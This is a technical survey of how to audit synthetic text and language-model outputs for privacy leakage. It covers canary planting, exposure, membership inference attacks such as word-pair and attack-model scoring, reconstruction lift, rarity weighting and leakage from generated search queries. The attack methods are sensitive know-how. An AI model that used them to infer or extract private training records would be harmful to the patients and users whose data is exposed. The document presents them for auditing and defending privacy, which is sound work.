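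The third step is easy to get wrong. If the prompts are openings of training records, their content will make the outputs closer to those records.

Suppose the clinic generates 10,000 outputs, and 5,600 are nearer to a training record. If the outputs were independent, the standard error under a 50% share would be √(0.5 × 0.5/10,000), or 0.5 percentage points. The observed 56% would be 12 standard errors above 50%, which is much too far to be explained by chance.

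The difference between the two sides is 5,600 − 4,400 = 1,200 outputs, or 12%. If some outputs were always drawn towards the training set and the rest were split evenly, 12% would be the share drawn towards it. But this doesn't mean 1,200 outputs leaked a record. Many may be only slightly closer to the training set, perhaps because it happens to contain more questions about sleep. The count also doesn't show which outputs to inspect.

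A standard error calculated as if outputs were independent is too small if they resemble each other. Suppose the outputs come in 100 groups of 100, such as repeated answers to the same prompt, and every output in a group is nearest to the same set. The clinic then has only 100 independent results, and the standard error is 5 percentage points. A share of 56% is 1.2 standard errors above 50%, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in four. The clinic should keep each group together when it calculates the uncertainty, as Barmina and colleagues did with repeated outputs.

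Generating more outputs doesn't always make the comparison more reliable. One generic record, such as "How do I stop taking my tablets?", may be the nearest match for a thousand outputs. All thousand matches then count toward whichever set that record was randomly assigned to, so part of the result depends on a single assignment. The clinic should check how many different records account for the excess matches.

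Matched controls can hide a leak when the same person's messages appear in both the training set and the held-back set. Suppose Maria Keller sent six messages and three landed in each set. An output that leaks one of her training messages may be closest to a held-back message that mentions the same divorce, in which case the leak counts as evidence against leakage. The clinic can avoid this by assigning all of a patient's messages to the same set and removing near-duplicates between the sets. The independent units are then patients rather than messages, and there may be far fewer of them.

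Rare leaks are hard to see in the share, because a single perfect copy of R moves it by at most 0.01 percentage points. The clinic should therefore also compare the closest matches. If 40 outputs are within a 10% edit distance of a training record and only two are that close to a held-back record, about 38 of the 40 are probably due to training, and a person can read all 40.

*Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* warns against deleting exact matches before release. A large enough synthetic table would eventually contain every plausible row by chance, so a missing row could reveal that it was real and had been filtered out. This worry is reasonable for tables with few columns. It is much weaker for a 15-word sentence like R, because nobody would expect R to appear by chance, and publishing it would be far worse than leaving it out.

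### Distance scores that miss leaks

The *distance to closest record* (DCR) is the distance from an output to its nearest real record. According to *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025), a distance of zero means that the generator has copied a record, and larger values supposedly mean more privacy. But researchers also use the name for other scores. In *LLM-TabLogic* (2025), DCR is the share of synthetic rows that are closer to the training data than to test data, so a higher score means less privacy.

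*Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) uses a third version, which counts unusually close matches. It first measures how far each record in one half of the real data is from its nearest neighbour in the other half. Suppose each half has 10,000 records and 5% of these distances are below 0.2. If the generator produces 10,000 rows and doesn't copy, about 500 should be within 0.2 of a real record. If 900 are, the score is 900/500 = 1.8. Without such a baseline, a reader can't tell whether a distance to closest record (DCR) of 0.6 is good or bad.

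Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, tested whether such scores detect leakage from synthetic tables. They generated more than 10,000 datasets from census and bank records, using three older types of generator. A dataset passed the usual test if the 5th percentile of its distances to the training data was at least as large as the same percentile for held-back real records. In seven of nine combinations of data and generator, every dataset passed, yet membership inference often worked on the same datasets. In one combination, the researchers attacked all 1,000 training records and reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54.

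Diffusion models, a newer type of generator, gave similar results. All 20 datasets, ten from each of two models, passed. But for one of the models, an attacker with access to it could identify more than 20% of the members in each dataset without wrongly flagging any non-member. Each test had only 200 non-members, so the true false-positive rate may be slightly above zero. The average distance to the training data didn't reliably indicate which datasets were vulnerable either.

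One record shows how a distance score can miss an obvious leak. Only one person in a US census dataset had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. The value appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets a generator produced when trained with that person's record, and in none when trained without it. Anyone who saw "Holland-Netherlands" in the output could tell that the person was in the training data. But the rows containing it differed from the person's record in so many other columns that they weren't its closest matches.

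Yao and colleagues studied tables rather than text, and they tested the 5th percentile and the average distance rather than the share of outputs nearer to the training set. But the share has the same weakness, because it depends on the whole record and gives no special weight to a rare detail. For example, output D, "Maria Keller sertraline withdrawal", could easily be nearer to a held-back question about sertraline withdrawal than to R.

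The clinic can partly correct this by comparing details as well as whole records. It can list the names and name-medicine pairs that occur in only one of the two sets, then count how many from each list appear in the outputs. If 30 names found only in the training set appear, but just two found only in the held-back set, the model is almost certainly revealing training names. Yao and colleagues object that a check like this catches only the kind of leak its designer thought of, and they recommend membership inference instead. Their attack on the older generators trained 1,000 extra models for each target record, which would take far too much computation for most language models. Planting canaries and holding back similar ones as controls takes less computation.

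## Auditing synthetic text with planted records

A canary audit has its matched controls built in. The auditor invents some records, plants a random half of them in the training data, and checks whether the synthetic text gives away which half. For a clinic that wants to publish synthetic chat logs, the audit works as follows:

1. Write 1,000 invented records in the format of the real ones.
2. Toss a coin for each. If it lands heads, add the record to the training data. If it lands tails, hold it back.
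3. Train the model and generate synthetic text exactly as for the planned release.
4. Score all 1,000 canaries in the same way for how strongly the synthetic text points to them.
5. Measure how well the scores separate the planted canaries from the unplanted ones.

A coin flip alone decides which canaries enter the training data, so the included and held-out canaries should score alike if nothing leaks. No patient has messages in both groups, and no public forum already has a copy of a record the clinic has just made up. Staff can also read the canaries or plant each one several times without exposing anyone.

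### Exposure

The simplest canary hides a random secret in a fixed sentence, such as "Tomas Weber, 62, asked on 9 May to cancel booking 4071." *The Secret Sharer* (2018), the paper by Carlini and colleagues that introduced canaries and appeared at a security conference in 2019, measures how well a model has memorized such a secret. The auditor computes the probability of the sentence with each of the 10,000 possible four-digit numbers, sorts the numbers from most to least probable, and finds the rank r of the planted one. With |Y| as the number of candidates,

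exposure = log₂ |Y| − log₂ r

Here log₂ 10,000 is about 13.3. If 4071 comes first, its exposure is 13.3. If it comes 20th, its exposure is 13.3 − 4.3 = 9.0, and if it comes 5,000th, 1. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs if they try the candidates in order.

A number the model has never processed has a 20/10,000, or 0.2%, chance of ranking in the top 20, so an exposure of 9 is good evidence when only one canary is tested. Among 500 canaries, about one would rank that high by chance.

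The secret is random so that memorizing it doesn't help the model with its task. *The Secret Sharer* calls such memorization unintended, and applies the method to Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests text for emails. The digit strings that Carranza and colleagues planted in their query generator were canaries of the same kind.

Exposure can detect memorization that sampling misses. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of codes planted in fine-tuning data, checks whether the model's responses contain the code and also compares the code's likelihood with that of other codes. The comparison can reveal a slight increase in likelihood even when the code never appears in a response. The paper also notes that the maximum exposure depends on the candidate set. If the auditor ranks the secret among only 1,000 candidates, exposure can't exceed 10, even if the model recites the secret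 every time. An exposure of 9 is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor states the number of candidates.

This calculation needs the model's probabilities. An auditor with only the synthetic text could fit a simple word model to it and use that model to rank the candidates. But if none of the 10,000 numbers occurs in the text, they all get the same probability and the rank is meaningless. Audits of synthetic text therefore use longer canaries, which have more words that could leave a trace in the text.

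### Two ways to summarise the scores

The usual summary is the AUC, here the share of pairs in which the planted canary scores higher than the unplanted one. Suppose three planted canaries score 9, 6 and 3, and three unplanted ones score 5, 4 and 1. The planted canary scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78.

A serious leak can produce an AUC close to 0.5. Suppose an attack identifies 10% of the planted canaries with certainty and guesses on the rest. Its AUC is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55. This attack is much worse for patients than one that reaches 0.55 by scoring every planted canary very slightly higher than unplanted ones, without being sure of any of them.

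The two attacks differ in their *true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate*. To measure it, the auditor sets the threshold so that it wrongly flags, say, 1% of the unplanted canaries, and reports the share of planted canaries that score above it. The attack that identifies a tenth of the planted canaries with certainty flags 10.9% of them. The attack with a slight, even advantage flags about 1.6%, assuming bell-shaped scores, compared with 1% for guessing.

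Estimating this figure reliably requires many canaries. With 500 unplanted ones, the 1% threshold depends on the five highest scores, so a few unusual canaries can change it substantially.

### Membership without copied passages

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus and colleagues ran this audit on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on SST-2, which has about 43,000 excerpts from film reviews, and on AG News, which has 120,000 news articles. The model then wrote as many synthetic texts as there were real ones, from prompts that named only a sentiment or a news topic. Each experiment had 1,000 canaries, and the researchers planted about half of them, 12 times each.

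Their best attack on the synthetic text fits a two-word-sequence model, which predicts each word from the one before it:

P(word | previous word) = (count of the pair + 1) / (count of the previous word + V)

V is the number of different words in the text. Suppose a clinic's synthetic logs contain 5,000 different words, and "taking" occurs 200 times, nine of them before "sertraline". The probability of "sertraline" after "taking" is then (9 + 1)/(200 + 5,000), or about 0.0019. The canary's raw score is the product of these probabilities over all its word pairs. Adding 1 to each count prevents a pair that never occurs in the text from making the score zero.

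Some canaries get high raw scores only because their words are common. To correct for this, the researchers divided each canary's raw score by its average score on synthetic text from four reference models, each trained on data that contained a different half of the canaries. Two other attacks replaced the word-pair probability with the average similarity between the canary and its 25 closest synthetic texts, measured by Jaccard similarity in one attack and by embeddings in the other.

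The table gives the AUC of each attack. "Ordinary" canaries are real texts from the same source, and "strange" ones are improbable texts that Mistral generated.

| Canaries | With model access | Word pairs | Jaccard | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ordinary | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.586 |
| Film reviews, strange | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.547 | 0.530 |
| News, ordinary | 0.993 | 0.676 | 0.590 | 0.565 |
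| News, strange | 0.996 | 0.654 | 0.552 | 0.506 |

The best results from synthetic text, 0.741 and 0.676, are slightly above the 0.71 and 0.66 that the paper's introduction reports. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the word-pair attack found 10.4% of the ordinary planted reviews and 5.0% of the ordinary planted news articles. With model access, the figures were 14.8% and 94.1%, so withholding the model reduced detection much more for the news articles than for the reviews.

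Word pairs worked better than similarity, which suggests that the trace of a canary is spread thinly over many synthetic texts. The researchers checked this with a related set of 50-word canaries, which they planted 16 times each and detected with an AUC of 0.760. They counted how many of each canary's word sequences occurred anywhere in the synthetic text:

| Length of sequence | Sequences per canary | Found, if planted | Found, if not planted |
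|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 49 | 29.6 | 28.0 |
| 4 words | 47 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 8 words | 43 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Eight-word overlaps were almost absent for both groups, so a clinic that searched this text for copied passages of at least that length would find almost nothing. The text still gives evidence of which canaries were in the training data.

The canary that the attack identified most confidently was an exception. Both the canary and the synthetic text contained the stock phrase "Embed from Getty Images" twice in a row, but the longest copied stretch was only 52 of the canary's 296 characters. Two of the reference models had also trained on this canary and neither reproduced the repeated phrase, so the same record can evidently leave a clear trace in one release and none in another.

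To train the reference models for these attacks, the attacker must know everything in the private dataset except which canaries it contains. No outsider would know this much, but the clinic does, so the requirement is reasonable for a worst-case audit. The attacks also improved when the researchers released more synthetic text from the same model, so a clinic that audits 10,000 synthetic messages and later publishes 100,000 should repeat the audit.

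### Why strange canaries leave few traces

*Perplexity* measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of n tokens with probabilities q₁, …, qₙ,

perplexity = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 250 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard for the model as choosing among 250 equally likely tokens. The strange canaries in the table had a perplexity of about 250, compared with about 100,000 for random tokens.

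With access to the model, the attack kept improving as the canaries' perplexity rose. A model can't predict a strange canary from general patterns in the language, so it has to memorize the details, and training sharply raises the probability it assigns to that canary. But with only the synthetic text, detection improved at first as perplexity rose, then declined towards chance.

A model asked for a film review starts the way film reviews start, so it almost never writes the beginning of a memorized string of nonsense. It would continue the string only after writing that beginning.

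Meeus and colleagues therefore designed canaries with an ordinary opening and an unusual ending. For the clinic, one might be "Peter Lang, 52, asked on 9 May how to stop taking lantern copper before the orchestra." The model will often write "asked on" and "how to stop taking" on its own, and each time it might continue into the memorized ending. To make these canaries, the researchers took the first words of a real text kept out of the training data and had the original Mistral model write the rest at a high *temperature*, a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely. They kept only canaries within 10% of a target perplexity. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, describes the same design and calls for more specialised or automated audits of generated text.

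With 16 copies of each canary and the perplexity target fixed at 31, a 30-word opening of ordinary text raised the AUC on film reviews from 0.673 to 0.760. On news, a 20-word opening raised it from 0.692 to 0.716, but a 10-word opening lowered it to 0.646. Canaries made entirely of ordinary text reached 0.741 on film reviews and 0.676 on news.

There is good evidence that an ordinary opening helps on film reviews. The evidence that the mixed design beats a wholly ordinary canary is weaker, because with about 500 canaries in each group, an AUC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.015. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the mixed design wasn't the best on either dataset. Wholly ordinary canaries did best on SST-2, with 10.1% found, and wholly strange ones did best on AG News, with 8.9%. A clinic could reasonably plant several kinds and report the results for each separately.

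### Training an attack model on the synthetic text

A word-pair model is a crude detector. It can't recognise a canary whose topic or phrasing has influenced the synthetic text without changing how often particular pairs occur. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, replaced it with a full language model. Their audit at Google has five stages:

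1. Generate 6,000 canaries and choose 3,000 at random to plant.
2. Fine-tune Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on about 466,000 Enron emails, some of them replaced by the planted canaries.
3. Have the fine-tuned model write 100,000 synthetic emails.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of Gemma 3 12B on the synthetic emails. This is the attack model.
5. Score each canary by how much more probable it is under the attack model than under the original Gemma:

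score = log P(canary | attack model) − log P(canary | original model)

Subtracting the second term corrects for canaries that are easy to predict anyway. If the synthetic emails contain many faint traces of a canary, training a model on all of them can combine those traces.

The paper's pseudocode lists the planted canaries as an input when training the attack model, which would invalidate the audit because the attack model would learn them directly. According to both the main text and the appendix, however, the attack model trained only on the 100,000 synthetic emails, for five passes. The results fit this description, since an attack model trained on the canaries should have detected them about as well as the fine-tuned model did, and this one did much worse.

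Gemma wrote most of the canaries. The researchers asked it for a realistic internal email at an American energy company around 2000 and varied the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.8, it wrote a plausible note about a delayed propane delivery. At 3, the emails soon turned into fragments from many languages. This method requires knowing the format of the private data but not reading any of it.

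#### The measure μ

Mitchell and colleagues summarise the separation between the two groups with a number called μ. Imagine that the scores of the unplanted canaries form a bell curve and those of the planted canaries form an identical curve, shifted to the right. μ is the size of the shift in standard deviations. For any threshold, it can be computed from the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR):

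μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so an attack that finds half the planted canaries while wrongly flagging 1% of the others has μ = 2.33. A μ of 0 means the attack does no better than guessing. With 3,000 canaries in each group and the researchers' smoothing, the highest possible μ is 7.17.

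The table shows results for canaries that the researchers planted ten times each. The attack in the first column of results uses a word-pair model without reference models, so it is weaker than the attack in *The Canary's Echo*.

| Canaries | μ, word pairs | μ, attack model | Found by attack model at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.87 | 17.2% |
| Temperature 2 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 32.7% |
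| Temperature 3 | 0.18 | 2.52 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary opening, unusual ending | 0.27 | 2.04 | 17.2% |
| Real emails kept out of the rest of the data | 0.23 | 1.45 | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | 0.20 | 0.61 | 2.4% |

Of the 3,000 planted canaries generated at temperature 2, the attack model found about 980, while wrongly flagging 30 canaries that had not been planted. The word-pair model found about 45, hardly more than guessing would. A clinic that ran only the word-pair audit would probably have concluded that this synthetic text was safe.

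μ is a somewhat generous summary, because the researchers take its highest value over a range of thresholds. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the attack model found 64.5% of the same canaries, which corresponds to a μ of only 1.65. The scores don't follow two neatly shifted bell curves, and the true-positive rates are easier to interpret.

#### Reconstruction lift

The researchers also tested whether the attack model could complete a canary. They gave it the first 50 tokens, let it write the next 10 with greedy decoding, and counted the completions within d edits of the original. Some endings are easy to guess, so they subtracted the successes on unplanted canaries:

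lift = (planted canaries completed within d edits) − (unplanted canaries completed within d edits)

If the attack model completed 200 planted and 20 unplanted canaries, the lift would be 180, or 6% of the 3,000 planted.

The attack model achieved a significant lift even though its training data contained only synthetic emails. Canaries generated at a temperature of 0.8 gave the strongest result, but higher temperatures were better for detecting membership. This makes sense because a bizarre ending is rarely the most likely continuation. An auditor measuring both risks should therefore plant canaries generated at more than one temperature.

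#### How much protection comes from withholding the model

The same scoring method works on the fine-tuned model and the attack model, so the two results are comparable. The researchers separated planted from unplanted canaries perfectly at the highest temperatures when they had access to the fine-tuned model. The best μ from the synthetic emails was about 2.5. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that releasing only the model's text, and not the model, gave significant protection in this setting. They didn't vary the number of synthetic emails, so a larger release could narrow the gap.

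### From a membership signal to a readable leak

A planted canary can score high without appearing in the synthetic text. If R left only a faint trace, a reader of the clinic's synthetic logs would learn nothing about Maria Keller, but an attacker who already had the full text of R could perhaps work out that it was in the training data. That can be harmful if membership is sensitive, for example because all the records come from patients of an addiction clinic. For an ordinary clinic, it is much less harmful than publishing her name next to her medicine.

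In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence. They split each dataset at random into training and held-back records, fine-tuned a small Gemma model on the training records, and searched its synthetic text for details that occurred in only one record. They call a match with a held-back record a *phantom*, since the model can't have learned it from that record. They also ran a version of the audit from *The Canary's Echo* on the same datasets.

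In a financial dataset with invented personal details, 763 rare details reappeared in the synthetic text, 492 from training records and 271 from held-back ones. The two sets of records were about equal in size, so about 221 of the matches are probably due to training. The canary audit detected no leakage, with an AUC of 0.48, which is close to chance.

The opposite happened with the Panorama+ dataset. When the researchers trained with DP, their search found no rare personal details or word sequences in the synthetic text, but the canary audit still reached a statistically significant AUC of 0.56. Neither method can replace the other, so a clinic should report separately how well an attacker can guess membership and what a reader can see in the text.

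The audit's result also depends on how the text was produced. Amin and colleagues also had a Gemini model rewrite every record in new words without personal details. On comments from the *New York Times* website, the canary audit gave an AUC of 0.51, while comparing embeddings of the most unusual 5% of real comments with the rewrites gave 0.93. Each rewrite keeps the meaning of a single comment, which embeddings can detect but a word-pair model mostly can't.

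### Repetition, canary choice and cost

Most of these results depend on repeated canaries. When Mitchell and colleagues planted each canary three times instead of ten, the share of canaries the attack model found at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 32.7% to 2.4% at temperature 2, and from 17.2% to 2.8% at temperature 0.8. A result for ten copies is relevant to an email quoted in nine replies, but it probably overstates the risk to a message that occurs once.

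Records that appear only once in the training data can still leak. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, planted unusual real records once each and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, without differential privacy. On posts about drug side effects, financial news and EU legislation, their best attacks reached AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83. These attacks identified 34 to 61% of the members (records used in training) while wrongly flagging at most 5% of the non-members. On hospital discharge summaries, the AUC was only 0.64, but rose to 0.77 for patients with at least eight additional illnesses.

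These collections had about 600 to 5,100 records, so a single record probably had more influence on the model than one email among 466,000. The figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because the researchers picked the best of 32 scoring methods after seeing the results, and each figure comes from only 100 synthetic releases. But an attack whose methods were chosen without the test data still reached 0.76 to 0.79 on the three collections with the strongest leakage. A clinic with a few thousand records should therefore plant some canaries only once, even if most of those go undetected.

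Averages over canaries are also a poor guide to any one patient's risk, so a low average doesn't show that R is safe. Sun and colleagues found that the records most at risk differed from one generator to another, and that no attribute of a record, such as its length or the rarity of its words, predicted the risk.

The best canary depends on how the clinic trains its model. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. In tests on Gemma 3 1B, Mitchell and colleagues found that canaries generated at temperatures of 0.8 to 1 were easiest to detect when the added set was very small, and that the best temperature rose to 2 as the set grew. When they trained all the model's parameters, even random tokens were detectable. An auditor who plants only random tokens when testing a LoRA-trained model may therefore find no leakage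 because the model couldn't learn those canaries. In one test with a tiny amount of DP noise, the result depended on the choice of canary, and only those that Gemma had generated exceeded the researchers' threshold for concern.

Planting many canaries can also make the model and its synthetic text less useful. At ten copies each, 3,000 canaries made up 6.4% of the Enron training data, and at high temperatures, large numbers of copies made the model noticeably worse at predicting real emails. In *The Canary's Echo*, a classifier trained on synthetic film reviews was 91.5% accurate without canaries and 89.3% accurate when the training data had included strange ones. The clinic could train a second model for the audit, but that doubles the training and tests a different model from the one it uses. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting the canaries in the final training run. The clinic would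 then have to audit the full text, search it for canaries, and remove any it finds before release.

The methods differ widely in how much computing they need. By Mitchell and colleagues' estimates, fine-tuning the 12-billion-parameter model took 128 chip-hours, generating 100,000 emails took 800, and training the attack model took another 128. A clinic that is generating the text anyway would need extra computing only for the attack model. Four reference models, each with its own 100,000 synthetic emails, would add about 3,700 chip-hours at the same rates. A word-pair model needs very little computing by comparison, but it detected almost nothing with a single release.

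### Paraphrased training data

A clinic might try to protect its patients by having a language model reword every record before training. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, tested how rewording affects membership inference in the context of copyright disputes, where a developer might paraphrase books to hide that it had trained on them.

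Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on text from five sources, including Wikipedia and PubMed, a database of medical research. One version of the model trained on the original text, and another trained on paraphrases that kept headings and citations but reworded the prose. The paraphrasing program wrote three candidates for each passage and chose the one that best combined similar meaning with different wording. A stricter version of the paraphrasing also removed names, numbers, dates and the document's structure. The researchers then tried to detect the original passages with eight attacks that query the model.

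| Training text (LoRA) | Average AUC of eight attacks | AUC of the strongest attack | Members found by the strongest attack at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66–0.69 | 0.84–0.92 | 12–20% |
| Paraphrased | 0.56–0.60 | 0.67–0.75 | 3–8% |
| Paraphrased, without facts or structure | 0.52–0.55 | 0.57–0.63 | 1–6% |

The ranges cover the five sources. The strongest attack compares the model's probability for a passage with that of a reference model. A control that used only the passages' words, not the model, scored 0.50 to 0.53, so the members weren't recognisable from their vocabulary alone.

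Paraphrasing clearly weakened the attacks, but it didn't remove the content. Three language models graded answers to questions about the training material, and the models trained on paraphrases scored 52.8 on average, compared with 49.5 for those trained on the originals and 47.8 for the model before fine-tuning. These differences are small and such grading is noisy, but they don't suggest that the model learned less from the paraphrases. When the researchers trained all of the model's parameters on paraphrases, the attacks still reached AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8.

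These results agree with Shilov and colleagues' finding that memorization depends mostly on shared wording, but they come from attacks with access to the model. Attacks that use only the synthetic text might give different results. If a clinic paraphrases its records, an audit using the original wording of R could find little even though the model has learned from the paraphrase that Maria Keller takes sertraline. The clinic should add its canaries before the paraphrasing step, score both the original and reworded version of each, and search the synthetic text for the canaries' names and medicines.

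## Leakage through generated search queries

Search queries are hard to check for leaks because they are short. Output D, "Maria Keller sertraline withdrawal", reveals a patient's medicine in four words. Output E, "How do I stop taking sertraline?", shares more words with R but reveals nothing about Maria Keller. Models write queries mainly as synthetic data for training search systems and as real searches that an agent sends to the web while it works.

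### Scoring a handful of words

D and E are far shorter than the usual minimum match lengths, and a much lower minimum would flag queries that strangers type every day. Carranza and colleagues found that fewer than 1.9% of real Bing queries also occur word for word in C4, a large collection of web pages, and that those tended to be generic search terms. An exact match on a short query is therefore often harmless.

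One remedy is *rarity weighting*, which gives each shared word a weight that depends on how few records contain it:

weight = log₂(N / n)

N is the number of records and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose the clinic has a million records:

| Word | Records containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keller | 8 | 16.9 |
| Maria | 500 | 11.0 |
| sertraline | 2,000 | 9.0 |
| stop | 62,500 | 4.0 |
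| taking | 125,000 | 3.0 |
| how | 500,000 | 1.0 |

D shares "Maria", "Keller" and "sertraline" with R and scores 36.9. E shares "how", "stop", "taking" and "sertraline" and scores 17.0.

Rare words aren't always private, though. A misspelling of "sertraline" that occurs in two records has a weight of 18.9, more than that of "Keller". Common words can also identify someone in combination. "Dentist", "Graz" and "HIV" may each occur in thousands of records, but only one patient may fit all three. Adding up the weights treats the words as independent, so the clinic should also count the patients whose records contain all of them.

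It is also useful to count how many different people have sent a query, as Inan and colleagues did for fragments of messages. A query like E, which hundreds of patients may have sent, doesn't identify any one of them. The clinic has to group queries by meaning first, because "stop sertraline" and "how do I come off sertraline" are different strings, and many harmless queries would otherwise look unique. The count can make a private query look safe. If twenty nurses look up Maria Keller's prescription, twenty users have sent something like D, but the query is still about one patient. For queries that contain a name, the number of people the query describes matters more than the number who sent it.

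No threshold works for every collection. In a practice with 1,000 records, no word can weigh more than 10.0, so D would score at most 30, even though it would be just as revealing. The clinic can set its own threshold using matched controls, such as queries from patients whose records it kept out of training. It should also review any query that combines a patient's name with a medical term, whatever its score.

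### Synthetic queries from private search logs

Carranza and colleagues designed their method for search systems whose documents are public, so that only the users' queries need protection. Training the search system itself with DP works badly, because the usual method compares each query with the documents that belong to other queries in the same batch. One query then influences many parts of the update, and it takes more noise to hide it. Their solution has three steps:

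1. Fine-tune a language model with DP to write a user's query when given the document that goes with it. They used T5, a family of open Google models, and nearly 533,000 query-document pairs from MS MARCO, a public dataset sampled from Bing logs.
2. Have the model write a new query for every document.
3. Train the search system on the documents and the new queries with ordinary methods. The DP guarantee still holds, because nothing computed only from the output of a DP procedure can weaken it.

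With the 220-million-parameter version of T5, the results were as follows:

| Privacy setting | Search quality | BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 0.259 | 0.294 | 0.976 |
| ε = 16 | 0.203 | 0.098 | 0.372 |
| ε = 8 | 0.191 | 0.094 | 0.343 |
| ε = 3 | 0.183 | 0.086 | 0.297 |

Search quality is scored from 0 to 1 by how well the system ranks its top ten results. A system trained on the real queries without DP scored 0.253, and one trained directly on the same queries with DP at ε = 16 scored 0.052. The synthetic queries preserved much more of the information useful for search, even though some were nonsense. For example, given a text about a Mickey Mouse programme, the model trained at ε = 3 wrote "what is in this code for dfr1".

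BLEU compares each synthetic query with the real query for the same document. MAUVE compares the two collections as a whole and approaches 1 when they are hard to tell apart. (The paper gives two BLEU scores for ε = 3. The other, 0.094, is identical to the score for ε = 8 and may be a copying mistake.)

Neither BLEU nor MAUVE measures leakage, so the drop in both scores doesn't show that leakage fell. Given a leaflet about stopping sertraline, a model that has only learned to write relevant queries will produce something close to a real patient's question, which raises BLEU. MAUVE rose from 0.297 to 0.712 when Carranza and colleagues switched to a 3-billion-parameter model at ε = 3, although the privacy guarantee stayed the same. A clinic could test for leakage by comparing BLEU on the training documents with BLEU on documents whose queries it kept out of training. A simpler check is to look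 for names in the synthetic queries that don't occur in the source document, since those names must have come from somewhere else.

#### Planted digit strings

To measure leakage, the researchers planted canaries of three types, each containing a random 10-digit string as the secret:

- a random query paired with the digit string alone
- a random query paired with its own document plus the string
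- a random query paired with an unrelated document plus the string

Each planted string was ranked against other candidates by the probability the model assigned to it, and the results were averaged over several runs. The exposure metric is based on this kind of ranking.

| Training | Copies of each canary | Average rank out of 100 | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 10 | 1 | 67% |
| No DP | 100 | 1 | 100% |
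| ε = 16 | 10 | 43 | 0% |
| ε = 16 | 100 | 32 | 0% |

Without DP, ten copies were enough to rank the canaries first, including many that the model didn't leak. With DP, their average rank was 32 after 100 copies. Guessing would give an average of about 50, so the model may have memorized the canaries slightly. The paper doesn't state how many canaries each average covers, which makes it hard to rule out chance.

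The zeros come from one attack and don't guarantee that nothing leaks. At ε = 16, the privacy bound allows a single query to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of almost nine million, and the bound is weaker still for repeated queries. The researchers tested only these two privacy settings, though stricter ones should leak less. They also planted every canary more than once, whereas a clinic's messages usually occur only once.

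Another difficulty is that, as the paper describes the canaries, the secret digits are in the document half of each pair, while the model writes only queries. The paper doesn't explain how the digits would get into those queries. A clinic worried about leaking names from patients' questions should put the canaries' secrets in the queries.

#### Sharing requests between organisations

*SYNAPSE* (Chakraborty and Gupta, 2026) extended this approach to several organisations. Its example is a group of clinics whose agents choose from the same catalogue of software tools. The agents would choose better if they knew how people ask for each tool, but the clinics can't pool their request logs. Instead, the clinics use DP to jointly train a model that writes example requests for each tool. For tools with usage records, the share of requests for which a correct tool ranked in the top five rose from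 32.3% to 57.2% in a simulation with 2,159 tools and ε = 4.

The accompanying leak check is a good illustration of how often short texts coincide. Chakraborty and Gupta generated 111,397 requests and found no exact copies of real ones. They then counted near-copies, meaning requests with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to a real one:

| Compared with | Near-copies from the DP-trained model | Near-copies from the untrained model |
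|---|---|---|
| Training requests | 37 | 7 |
| Development requests | 169 | 1 |
| Test requests | 156 | 12 |

The DP-trained model had never processed the development and test requests, but its output resembled them more often than it resembled the training data. A clinic that counted only the 37 matches with training data might have reported them as leaks. Fine-tuning probably taught the model the general style of the requests, which brought its output closer to all three sets.

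However, the three sets aren't properly matched. Before training, the researchers removed 151 requests from the training pool because they closely resembled development or test requests, so the most ordinary requests may remain only in those two sets. A fairer test paired each training request with an unused request for the same tools and classified the one closer to the synthetic text as the training request. The AUC was between 0.491 and 0.496, no better than chance.

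That is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. Chakraborty and Gupta describe their attacks as weak, and nearest-neighbour similarity was also among the poorer detectors in *The Canary's Echo*. Chakraborty and Gupta compared the DP-trained model only with an untrained one, so the check doesn't show how much leakage DP prevented. Language models wrote all the "real" requests, which contain no patients' secrets. The DP guarantee covers single requests, not everything one patient sends.

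Related work protects the documents instead of the queries. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) describes generating a synthetic document collection once, so answering more questions from it doesn't use more of the privacy budget.

### When harmless queries add up

An agent's queries are a more direct risk because they leave the organisation as soon as the agent sends them. They can also reach parties beyond the search engine. TechSpot reports that Packer and Manić traced the ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console to a web address at the start of each leaked query. Google had split the address into the words "openai", "index" and "chatgpt", so the prompts appeared in the reports of unrelated websites that ranked highly for those words.

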